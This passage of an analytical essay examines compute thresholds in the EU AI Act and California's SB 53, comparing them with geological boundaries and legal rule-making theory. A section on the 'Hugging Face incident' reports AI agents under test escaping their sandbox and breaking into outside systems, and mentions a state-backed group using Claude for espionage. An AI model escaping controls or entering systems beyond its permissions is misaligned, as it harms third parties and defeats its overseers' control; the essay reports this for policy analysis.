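The large-scale estimates are the most relevant to these laws, because training runs at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ are both very large. They give a delay of between a year and a half and four years. But the two studies of training end in 2023, and both rely on how well models predict text. Developers have since put much more effort into training models to reason through problems and use tools, and text-prediction scores are a poor measure of those skills. The rate for a dangerous skill such as finding software flaws could be well outside the range in the table.

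If the value of a new method depends on scale, as the Gundlach result suggests, two developers working at different scales gain different amounts from it even if they adopt it in the same month. The compute needed for a capability therefore varies between developers as well as over time, so in geological terms it is diachronous.

### Small models that learn from large ones

A developer can give a model a capability with much less compute if somebody else's model already has it. Distillation does this by training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems.

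*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a fairly direct test by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its researchers trained two copies of an existing model with 32 billion parameters. They trained one by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for correct answers over more than 10,000 steps. They trained the other on about 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions from their much larger model, R1. On a hard American mathematics competition, the copy trained by reinforcement learning got 47.0% of the problems right, and the copy trained on the examples got 72.6%.

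Training on the 800,000 examples would barely have changed the model's total training compute, because it had already been trained on trillions of tokens. The EU does count compute used to generate training data, but generating some worked solutions takes far less compute than training the larger model did. California's definition, which the California Department of Technology reproduces, does not mention the training of a separate teacher model.

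Distillation requires someone to train the large model first. A compute threshold meant to warn of new capabilities can therefore still identify the model in which they first appear, and distillation only shortens the time before smaller models match it. Distillation is a much bigger problem for a threshold meant to mark every model with a dangerous capability.

### Computation after training

Training compute stops accumulating when training ends, but a developer or user can still use more computation, called inference-time compute, each time the model answers. For example, the model can write out a long chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best attempt.

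Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave a DeepSeek model a set of real software bugs to fix. With one attempt at each, it fixed 15.9% of them. When they let the same model make 250 attempts at each and counted a bug as fixed if any attempt worked, it fixed 56%, more than the 43% that the best system of the time fixed in a single attempt. This approach works well for software because automatic tests can pick out the successful attempt, but it helps less where nobody can easily tell a good answer from a bad one.

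Writing answers takes very little compute next to a legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At about two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion parameters would use about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP to write an answer of 10,000 tokens, and 5 × 10¹⁷ to write 250 of them, which is one twenty-millionth of the threshold. The compute adds up over millions of users, but someone with a single important problem can obtain this much.

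Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, names scaffolding and compression as two other ways capability has moved out of the training run. Compression lets people run a capable model on their own computers. Ansari surveyed the EU threshold, the revoked American order and Britain's non-statutory code of practice, and found that none attaches a duty to inference-time compute. The paper also lists ways a developer could deliberately stay below a training threshold, such as fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of an existing one, or relying on more inference-time compute.

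According to Ansari, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training "may require only" 10²⁴ if the model compensates with repeated attempts and longer reasoning. Ansari reports no experiment showing this hundredfold reduction, so it should be read as a possibility. The paper's claim that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier is easier to accept if it means that training compute alone doesn't determine it. Training still matters, since Brown and colleagues could raise their model's score with more attempts only because the model sometimes got the answer right. Ansari nonetheless considers compute thresholds a useful way to pick out models for closer inspection.

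### Claude models below the California line

Anthropic is among the leading AI developers. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company and one of the researchers behind the 2020 scaling laws, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A model below that threshold is not a "frontier model" under the laws of California, New York or Illinois.

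This is the clearest sign so far that the American threshold is missing models that its drafters would have wanted to include. But McCandlish gave no figures for individual models. "Most" could mean that Anthropic's largest and most capable models are above the line and its smaller, cheaper ones are below it, in which case the threshold would be working much as intended. How far the others fell below 10²⁶ also matters. If they were at 9 × 10²⁵, the threshold may need only a small adjustment, but if they were at 10²⁵, it may no longer be useful.

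The legal effect is limited because California regulates developers as well as models. A company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer even if its later models fall below it. Its general duties, such as publishing a safety framework if it is large enough, would continue. Duties specific to a frontier model would not apply to a model below the threshold.

California's legislators wrote in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation might then be needed (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, Anthropic called the 10²⁶ threshold "an acceptable starting point" when it endorsed the bill in September 2025, but warned that some powerful models might not be covered.

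Those two authors also worry that developers will stop training just short of a threshold to avoid regulation, and that the resulting models will be more prone to error and bias than if training had continued. McCandlish's statement is not evidence that this happens. A company can stay below 10²⁶ because it has found ways to reach the capability it wants with less compute, and Anthropic would have gained little by avoiding a law it had publicly supported.

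### Too many models above the European line

A fixed threshold can also include models that nobody needs to watch closely. The threshold of 10²⁵ was meant to identify the most advanced models, and only one or a few met it when the EU chose it in 2023. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will have passed it by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10²⁶, the forecast is 45 to 148 models, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% intervals.

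The forecast works from the top down, starting with a projection of the total compute that developers and users will use for AI. Training compute for the notable models in Epoch AI's database grew by a factor of 6.3 a year from 2017 to 2023, but a more detailed analysis of chip supply and spending gave a factor of 3.4 for AI as a whole. The forecast gives the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, which results in a growth factor of 4.1 a year.

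They then assumed that 40% of this computation would go into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% into training models for release in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to research experiments and running models for users.

Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 90% of it. Models in the next tenfold band down used nearly all the rest. In most years, each band used 8 to 13 times as much compute in total as the band below it. Since each model in the higher band also used about ten times as much, the bands held roughly similar numbers of models. As the largest runs grow, more of these bands rise above a fixed threshold, and the number of models above it grows faster every year.

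The forecast has some weak points. Kumar and Manning chose the three-to-one weighting by judgement. They also had to guess how much of each year's compute would go into the largest run, and allowed anything from 5% to 50% as a starting range. Epoch AI's database leaves out models that attract little notice, so it probably undercounts models well below the frontier.

Kumar and Manning cite Epoch AI's April 2025 count of about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP and two above 10²⁶. Reaching 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028 would require growth of about 60% a year, and reaching 103, the bottom of their range, would require about 40%. Neither rate seems high for an industry whose largest training runs have been growing four- or fivefold a year. Epoch AI's own projection for 10²⁶, which the Center for Data Innovation cites, gives figures for 2027 and 2030. Steady growth between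 them would mean about 56 models by 2028 and 107 by 2029, so the two forecasts broadly agree. If other leading developers are finding, as Anthropic has, that they can release good models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, both forecasts may be too high for that level, which is the American threshold.

The number of models above the line will differ from the number the EU regulates. Some will be available only in other countries, such as China, and Kumar and Manning were unsure whether image and video generators would count as general-purpose. Companies that modify someone else's model may take on duties of their own, which could raise the number regulated.

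Whether this growth is a mistake depends on what the threshold is for. Kumar and Manning expect only about 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run. If the EU wants to single out the most advanced models, the threshold will cover most of the 165 unnecessarily. If it wants to cover models above some fixed level of danger, the growth may be justified. If efficiency triples each year, a 10²⁵-FLOP run in 2028 would match a run of about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP using 2023 methods. The resulting model would be unremarkable for its time but still far more capable than the one the negotiators had in mind.

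### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this to the state. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing of two state Assembly committees on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to a transcript from CalMatters (2026).

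Snow did not say which of the law's tests had ruled the incident out, so he may not have meant the compute threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, responded by listing several of the tests, which concern computing, money, deaths or injuries, and a billion dollars of damage.

According to the committees' own briefing for the hearing, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause over $1 billion of damage. No public account of the break-in describes such harm. The law firm O'Melveny describes the statutory definition in similar terms. For example, the theft of a frontier model's weights (its parameters) counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission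 Local that SB 53 was not meant to make AI companies report every security breach, which also suggests that the duty depends on the type of incident rather than the size of the model.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives the same explanation and adds another, that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That is a little too broad, because the exclusion applies only to incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, and only when the evaluation was designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI's evaluation instead measured how well its models could hack. Lawyers could argue about whether the exclusion fits, but the state would also have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

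The harm test is therefore the most likely reason, though the state has not confirmed it. The briefing doesn't give the training compute of the models involved, so they may or may not have been above 10²⁶. This probably made no difference, because an incident without deaths, injuries or enormous damage would have fallen outside the ordinary reporting rule even if California had set its compute threshold at a thousandth of the present figure. OpenAI seems to have read the law in a similar way. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require monitoring for conduct that could breach another organisation's security.

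The incident is poor evidence that compute thresholds fail, though it is sometimes offered as proof. It does show that a law can have a second threshold, set at a level of harm, and that this second threshold can be the one that matters. Snow told the hearing that the state knew about this incident, and similar ones at Anthropic and Meta, only because the companies had chosen to disclose them.

### Harm on its own timetable

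Capability and harm can be far apart in computer security. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at Anthropic, told the same hearing that the company's models had scored close to zero on its security tests about two years earlier. In 2025 they began beating human competitors in hacking contests. In April 2026, a model called Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

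The misuse case that Guru described as the biggest came seven months before the more capable Mythos Preview, so harm did not simply follow capability. The case dated from September 2025, and involved a group backed by the Chinese state that used Claude to spy on 30 organisations. The AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and the tools were ordinary ones that anybody could get. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which were less likely to misuse it. About 50 of them used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software within a month.

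Safeguards can likewise keep a capable model from causing harm. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its records and found three cases in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations during tests. Guru said that the safeguards on the publicly released versions would have prevented this. Adding those safeguards barely changes a model's training compute, and someone who obtains a copy may be able to remove them.

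The harm a model can do also depends on the victim. Snow pointed out that California has more than 1,300 water districts, from very large to very small, and that they are not equally able to protect themselves. A model that poses little threat to a big utility with its own security staff could seriously threaten a district without any.

Businesses are also adopting AI at very different speeds. Census Bureau survey figures reported in December 2026 show that a quarter of US businesses use it, compared with over 60% of computing and publishing firms. These figures count any use, however minor or extensive, so they roughly indicate exposure but don't measure harm. Still, a fault in a popular model would affect many software companies long before it affected most builders or restaurants. Most of a model's users can also adopt it years after its release. Its training compute doesn't increase when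 they do, though the EU's criteria for designating models also consider reach.

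## Is a compute threshold a golden spike or another kind of boundary?

A golden spike marks a single moment, whereas a compute threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP is a quantity that developers reach at different times, and that most will never reach. OpenAI passed it with GPT-4, announced in March 2023, and Huawei passed it with a model announced in April 2025. In geological terms, the crossing of a compute threshold is diachronous, while a golden spike is isochronous by definition.

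### When developers crossed the two lines

Epoch AI has listed 33 models that it estimates took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The table below shows the earliest listed model from seven of the developers, and three models that probably also passed 10²⁶ FLOP. The last of these, Grok 4, comes from a separate summary in which Epoch AI calls its training run the largest known. The dates show when the developers announced the models.

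| Announced | Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| November 2023 | Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | High precision |
| December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | Low precision |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision |
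| August 2024 | Grok 2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | High precision |
| February 2025 | Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High precision |
| April 2025 | Pangu Ultra | Huawei | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | High precision |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10²⁶ | None given |

GPT-4 was the first model at the 10²⁵ scale, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, and Grok 3 was the first above 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Training compute rose about 22-fold in the 23 months between them, or five times a year, the same rate that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives for frontier language models since 2020. Huawei announced its first listed model above the European line (10²⁵) two months after xAI announced Grok 3, which was above the Californian line (10²⁶).

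Developers announce models after the training runs have crossed the compute thresholds. OpenAI has said that it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the run must have passed 10²⁵ FLOP at least seven months before the public heard of the model. The data table *Compute-intensive models* lists Grok 3 at 4.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an estimate based on the training time on a cluster of 100,000 chips. If that is right, the run passed 10²⁶ FLOP a little over a fifth of the way through. Only the developers could give the exact day on which either run crossed its threshold.

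The estimates also have wide margins of error. Epoch AI considers the best records in its main database, *AI Models*, accurate within a factor of 3, the next grade within 10 and speculative ones within 30. The table uses different names for the first two grades, but they seem to correspond. Grok 3 would still be above 10²⁶ if its estimate were three times too high. GPT-4's position is less certain on paper, because an error of up to tenfold in either direction could put it anywhere from a fifth of the European threshold to twice the Californian one. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI suggests a range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so it may never have crossed the American threshold. The figure Inflection AI reported for its own model is almost exactly the European threshold. The EU's presumption applies only above 10²⁵, so rounding could decide which side that model was on.

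Epoch AI had no training details for several models, including Claude 3 Opus, so it estimated their compute from test scores. It plotted scores against compute for models whose compute it knew, drew a curve and read off the missing figures. When it tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for a DeepSeek model was 4.6 times too high. This is a reasonable way to fill gaps in a list, but the resulting entries assume the same link between compute and capability that the laws assume, so nobody should use them as evidence for that link.

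For 2026 there is much less to go on. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models. It quotes a guess of about 10²⁷ FLOP for Mythos from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. A calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* arrives at a similar figure by supposing that a company ran 200,000 chips for three months (about 7.9 million seconds) at 40% of their top speed:

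200,000 × (2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second) × 0.4 × (7.9 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Every input here is a guess about what a company of that size could plausibly do. For instance, the chip speed is for calculations with 8-bit numbers, and the same chips are about half as fast with 16-bit ones.

Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The fullest public statement of this is in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). A passage quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that many of the models used "considerably less". A reply to the post notes that the claim covers most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, but that the largest, such as Mythos, could have used more. So some of the leading models of 2026 probably fall below a threshold that xAI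 had already crossed when it announced Grok 3 in February 2025. A compute threshold doesn't order models by date or ability the way a golden spike orders the layers of a cliff, where everything above the spike's level is younger than everything below it.

### Four kinds of boundary

Geologists use other boundaries besides golden spikes and standard ages. They also draw boundaries where a fossil species first appears and where the type of rock changes, and neither kind has to be the same age everywhere.

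| Boundary | What is fixed | What varies from place to place | How geologists recognise it | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden spike | A point in one section, and so a moment | The depth of the level and the signals near it | The primary marker, checked against others | A rule for every model released after one named model; no compute law works this way |
| Standard age | A number of years | Which rocks lie at that age, and whether anything changed then | Radioactive dating | A date on which legal duties begin |
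| First appearance of a fossil species | The presence of the species | The age, because the species spreads | Finding and identifying the fossil | A developer's first model above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Base of a rock type | The kind of rock | The age, often by a large margin | Examining the rock itself | The class of models above 10²⁵ FLOP |

Crossings of a compute threshold resemble the appearance of a fossil species in rock. Geologists distinguish a species' first appearance anywhere on Earth from its lowest occurrence in a particular cliff. The first appearance is one event with one date, although nobody may ever find the exact bed. The lowest occurrence is what a geologist finds, and it can be much later. The species may have taken a long time to reach that coast, the water there may have been too deep for it, or the earliest individuals may have been so rare that no collector has found one.

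As far as anyone knows, GPT-4's crossing of 10²⁵ was a first appearance in the strict sense. The other developers' crossings are like lowest occurrences, and they came later for comparable reasons. A company may lack the chips for such a large run or find a smaller one good enough. Some crossings could also have gone unrecorded. Besides its 33 models, Epoch AI names 22 that it believes are below 10²⁵ but can't confidently rule out.

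The level of a fossil's first appearance doesn't change if younger beds at the same site lack the species. Similarly, a developer's later models can use less compute than its earlier ones, as OpenAI's GPT-5 did, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*. California's law treats a developer's first model above the threshold the way geologists treat a first appearance, since one such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer.

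The comparison is limited because a species evolves once and then spreads, so it can only arrive in a region from somewhere it already lived. Meta needed chips, data and money to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, but nothing from OpenAI, and could in principle have passed it first.

The *number* in a compute threshold is closer to a standard age than to a golden spike. Like the 2,500 million years that mark the start of the Proterozoic, 10²⁵ is a round figure, probably chosen because it was near the level its authors had in mind. In both cases, new measurements can change which side of the line something falls on, but they don't move the line. Better information about a training run, for example, can show that a model was below 10²⁵ after all. The European Commission can change the EU threshold, but the change takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council of member governments objects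 within three months, a period that either can extend by another three.

But a standard age is a number of years, so it still picks out a moment. Geologists set boundaries by other quantities when they classify rock. On the scale that most of them use, grains of sediment count as sand up to 2 millimetres across and as gravel above that. The 2-millimetre limit is a round number chosen by agreement, and it applies to a property of the sample itself. A bed of gravel can be any age, and one end can be younger than the other, as with the beach sand that a rising sea leaves behind.

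This is probably the closest match for a compute threshold. The law sorts models by a measurable property, and developers produce models with that property at different times. A regulator who knows that a model is above 10²⁵ FLOP can infer almost nothing about its age, except that no one is known to have trained such a model before 2022.

### What the golden-spike label gets right

One could still call a compute threshold a golden spike because it is a single public reference point. People who study AI use 10²⁵ FLOP much as the AWG wanted geologists to use its boundary, as a fixed line for comparing other changes. Epoch AI searches for models above this threshold, Kumar and Manning forecast how many there will be, and anyone who disputes their figures is at least referring to the same threshold.

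A fixed amount of compute also makes some useful comparisons possible. GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2022. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took about 3.4 × 10²⁵, and it was much the better programmer. Since the two totals are not far apart, most of the improvement must have come from something other than a bigger training run. (The comparison is loose. Epoch AI's figure for the Claude model rests on the company's remark that training cost "a few tens of millions of dollars", and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.)

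A stratigrapher uses a golden spike to compare different places at the same time, such as Tunisia, Argentina and China when the El Kef layer formed, whereas an AI researcher uses a compute threshold to compare different dates at the same level of compute. Both need a shared reference, and in that loose sense a compute threshold can be called a golden spike. The label is misleading if someone infers from it that models above the threshold belong to a later stage of AI than models below it.

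The label also implies more supporting evidence than there is. Finney held that a good golden spike should have many different signals close to it. For a compute threshold, those signals would be abilities that appear at about the same amount of training in different companies' models. Grok 4 is a discouraging case. It was the largest known run, and xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model had used. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked training methods that its competitors had. If so, a regulator judging Grok 4 by its compute would have overestimated its abilities.

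Lawmakers who wanted to single out large models had to set a quantity of compute, because a moment in time cannot separate large models from small ones made in the same week. A law based on a golden spike could have put extra duties on every model trained after GPT-4's training run passed 10²⁵ FLOP. That boundary would have been the same for everyone, but nearly useless, because it would have covered every student project since 2022 along with the models that worried people.

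### The dates in the AI Act

Lawmakers do need dates to settle when duties begin. The AI Act became law on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The duties for developers of general-purpose models, including the extra ones for models with systemic risk, began on 2 August 2025. If a model was already on the EU market before that day, its developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

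These dates work like standard ages. Each is the same for every developer, whatever its models can do, and legislators could set it without needing a change in the technology to occur that day.

The European Union amended the Act in 2026 but kept all three dates. The amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has been in force since 27 July. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which include some systems used in hiring and in medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The European Union explains in the recitals that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies that check compliance. The start date for general-purpose models is in point (b) of a list in Article 113. The amendment rewrote points (a) and (c) and added a point (d), but left point (b) unchanged. It also kept the Act's general start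 date of 2 August 2026, when the Commission's enforcement powers take effect. It replaced paragraph 2 of Article 111 and added paragraph 4, but did not change the 2027 deadline in paragraph 3.

A model's position therefore depends on when it first went on the EU market:

| First on the EU market | Developer's duties apply | Commission can fine for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 August 2025 | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2027 |
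| 2 August 2025 to 1 August 2026 | From release at the latest | From 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2026 or later | From release at the latest | From the same time |

Developers of models in the middle row had to meet the duties for up to a year before the Commission could fine anyone for ignoring them. The Act also applies to older models, starting two years later, though Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025 that it might not apply to them at all.

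For example, xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 29 days later, on 7 August. If each model went on the EU market at its launch, xAI has until August 2027 to meet the Act's duties for Grok 4, while OpenAI had to meet them for GPT-5 from the first day. According to Transformer, neither model was clearly more capable. Grok 4 got the later deadline even though it had taken more compute, which made it the more worrying model by the Act's own proxy.

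The deadline does not measure capability, so treating equally capable models differently is not a mistake about capability. A developer that finished a model before the rules applied may not have kept the records they require, and it seems fair to allow some time to fix that. Geologists accept a similar result when they put two identical beds of sand into different epochs because one is slightly older. But that classification does not affect the sand, whereas under the Act, people exposed to two equally capable models have less legal protection against one of them for almost two years.

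The Center for Data Innovation complains that models with identical capabilities may face different rules because one took less compute to train. This inequality has no end date, unlike the one created by different deadlines, which lasts only until 2 August 2027. If a developer reaches GPT-5's level with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, its model stays outside the systemic-risk group unless the Commission designates it individually.

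The Act is more lenient towards older high-risk systems. A system already in use when the high-risk rules begin is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers of general-purpose models have no such exemption, but they can withdraw an old model before the 2027 deadline. Leading companies replace their models so often that many released before August 2025 may be off the market by then.

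## Where does the comparison between geological and legal boundaries break down?

Grok 4 was released 29 days before GPT-5 and so got a much later deadline under the AI Act, although neither model was clearly more capable. Sharp legal lines often have results like this. Legal theorists have long debated when such lines are worth having, but their arguments apply only partly to geology.

### Rules, standards and a driving age

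A legislature that wants responsible drivers might set the minimum driving age at sixteen, using age as a proxy for responsibility. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, uses this example to show that legislators can know from the start that a rule will sometimes fail to serve its purpose. The age limit is over-inclusive because it stops some careful fifteen-year-olds from driving, and under-inclusive because it lets some reckless forty-year-olds drive. DeCew, who reviewed the book in which Schauer set out this theory, explains that Schauer does not consider such rules defective. In his view, a bad fit only raises the question of whether to keep the rule or revise it.

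The exact driving age is arbitrary within a range. No study could show that people become responsible on their sixteenth birthday and not a month later, but a driving age of nine or forty would be plainly wrong. Without an age limit, officials would have to judge the maturity of every child who wanted to drive, and they would often disagree. Most licensing authorities also require a driving test, so the age limit only determines who may take it.

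*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the effort needed to write and use rules and standards. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, for example that nobody under sixteen may drive. With a standard, such as a ban on driving without enough maturity, a court or official settles the content afterwards. Rules usually take more effort to write, because lawmakers have to decide details such as the minimum age in advance. Standards usually take more effort to use, because people have to guess what a court would decide. People are also more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires.

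If lawmakers spend an extra amount A working out a rule that saves an amount b each time someone applies it, the rule is the cheaper choice once people apply it more than A ÷ b times. Drivers, parents and police officers apply a driving age millions of times. Far fewer models will cross a compute threshold, so most of the saving comes from models below it, whose developers can quickly tell that they have no extra duties.

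Kaplow separates the question of how simple a law is from whether it is a rule or a standard. A driving law could combine age with hours of supervised practice and still be a rule, because lawmakers would have settled the test in advance. Some over- and under-inclusion therefore comes from keeping rules simple, and could occur under a simple standard too. California's test of compute and revenue is still a rule, though a slightly more complex one than a test of compute alone.

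In Schauer's account, officials must follow a rule even when it gives the wrong result. He calls the generalisation behind such a rule "entrenched". If examiners let every careful fifteen-year-old drive, the age limit would be only a rule of thumb. Real laws lie on a continuum between entrenched rules and rules of thumb. California's threshold is closer to the entrenched end than the EU's rebuttable presumption is.

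### Small steps with large effects

Kolber (2016), in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, criticises laws whose effects change abruptly at a line. He calls a law smooth if a gradual change in what it measures gradually changes the consequences, as with a dimmer switch. In a bumpy law, a small change sometimes makes a dramatic difference and sometimes makes none. He accepts that the law has to draw lines, but thinks their effects need not be so dramatic.

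*Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) takes most of its examples from criminal law. In many American states, a reckless driver who kills a pedestrian may be guilty of either manslaughter or murder, depending on how extreme the recklessness was. Kolber points out that jurors have to find the dividing line without any unit of recklessness, and usually without knowing the sentence for either crime. A small error in placing the line can keep someone in prison decades longer than necessary.

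Compute thresholds have a unit, but they too can attach very different legal duties to nearly identical cases. Suppose one developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another uses 1.01 × 10²⁵, which is 2% more. If the scaling law L ∝ C^(−0.05) holds for both, the second model's loss is only about 0.1% lower, since 1.02^(−0.05) ≈ 0.999. Yet the EU presumes that only the second has high-impact capabilities, because it exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer takes on all the extra duties. A driving age is also a sharp cutoff, but a fifteen-year-old has to wait a year at most, whereas a finished model just below a compute threshold may stay below it permanently.

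### Names and duties

At a geological boundary, only the name changes abruptly. When geologists found the marker fossil at La Serre below the golden spike, the boundary became harder to trace, but nobody gained or lost legal protection. Changing a name can cause practical problems, as the Australian fisheries researchers found when their crayfish needed a new one. Still, people can often ignore an official name. The IUGS (2024) rejected the Anthropocene as an epoch and expected people to go on using the word, whereas a legislature that repeals a compute threshold ends the duties that depend on it.

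Because legal errors have costs, the best place for a legal line depends on how large those costs are. Suppose that regulating a harmless model wastes an amount b, and that failing to regulate a dangerous one costs h. If a share p of some group of models is dangerous, it is worth regulating the whole group when

p × h > (1 − p) × b

which is the same as p > b ÷ (b + h). If h is 99 times b, regulation is worthwhile once more than 1% of the group is dangerous. This assumes that the duties always prevent the harm. If they work only half the time, the figure rises to about 2%.

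A regulator setting a compute threshold has to weigh the burden of regulating a harmless model against the harm of leaving a dangerous one unregulated, while a geologist placing a golden spike has no such errors to weigh. Training compute measures neither the burden nor the harm, so a regulator who knew exactly how compute relates to capability could still put the threshold in the wrong place. The two errors also affect different people. A developer whose harmless model is regulated knows about it and can complain, but people harmed by a dangerous model below the threshold may never have heard of the model.

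This weakens the case for relying on a single number alone, especially where the duties are heavy. If crossing the threshold only means filling in a form, b is small and a crude threshold does little damage. The larger b and h are, the more effort is justified to find out which models are dangerous.

### Deciding before the effects arrive

Geologists defined the base of the Holocene using ice from before and after it. From nearly 12,000 years of later layers, they could tell that the ice age had not resumed. When the EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2023, only one or a few models exceeded it, and the negotiators could not study what later models would do. Schauer warns that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may give the wrong result in circumstances its writers could not have imagined.

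Lawmakers draw lines in the dark, as Kolber puts it, when they can't compare the effects of different thresholds. A company deciding how many parts to order can forecast the profit from each possible order. The EU's negotiators had no comparable way to forecast how much harm a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations would prevent compared with one of 3 × 10²⁵.

Geologists have sometimes been in a similar position. They set the original start of the Cryogenian period before they had good dates for its glaciations, and placed it far too early. The AWG's case for an epoch also rested partly on a forecast, and Gibbard objected to that.

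Geologists can wait to set a boundary because the mud at Crawford Lake will probably still be there in a century, but legislators who wait may leave people exposed to harm. A standard that a court applies after a model's release may come too late for the people the model has already harmed. Developers can estimate training compute in advance, so the need to act early strengthens the case for using it as a marker, though it doesn't make 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ any more likely to be the right number.

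### French firms with 49 employees

Companies may change their behaviour because of a legal threshold, whereas the clay at El Kef didn't change when geologists put a boundary at its base. Economists have studied an example in France, where a firm that reaches 50 employees has to set up a works council, which represents the staff, with a budget of at least 0.3% of the firm's payroll. The firm also needs a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, and must send the government detailed monthly reports on its employment contracts.

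*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007, about 2.2 million firms a year. Its main estimates come from manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. The number of firms fell sharply between 49 and 50 employees. Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size, with 12% having exactly the same number a year later, compared with 4% of firms with 47 employees and 2% of firms with 52.

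To estimate the cost of the rules, the economists needed to know how many firms of each size France would have had without them. Firm sizes usually follow a power law: the number of firms with n employees is proportional to n^(−β), where β was about 1.8 in the French data. On a chart with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. The economists assumed that better managers run larger firms, and that the rules act like a tax on labour in firms with 50 or more employees. Such a tax should produce a bulge of firms just below 50 employees and a gap just above. Beyond the gap, the line should continue lower down with the same slope, because firms that pay the tax hire fewer people.

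The size of that drop gives the tax rate. If the rules multiply the cost of labour by τ, they multiply the number of firms at each size beyond the gap by

T = τ^(−(β − 1) ÷ (1 − θ))

In the model, output is proportional to n^θ, where n is the size of the workforce. The economists took θ = 0.8 from earlier research and estimated τ at 1.023, equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. This gives T ≈ 1.023^(−4) ≈ 0.91, so beyond the gap, which ended at about 59 employees, there were about 9% fewer firms at each size than the pattern among smaller firms predicted. The estimated tax depends heavily on θ, and would be 0.7% with θ = 0.9 and 5.9% with θ = 0.5.

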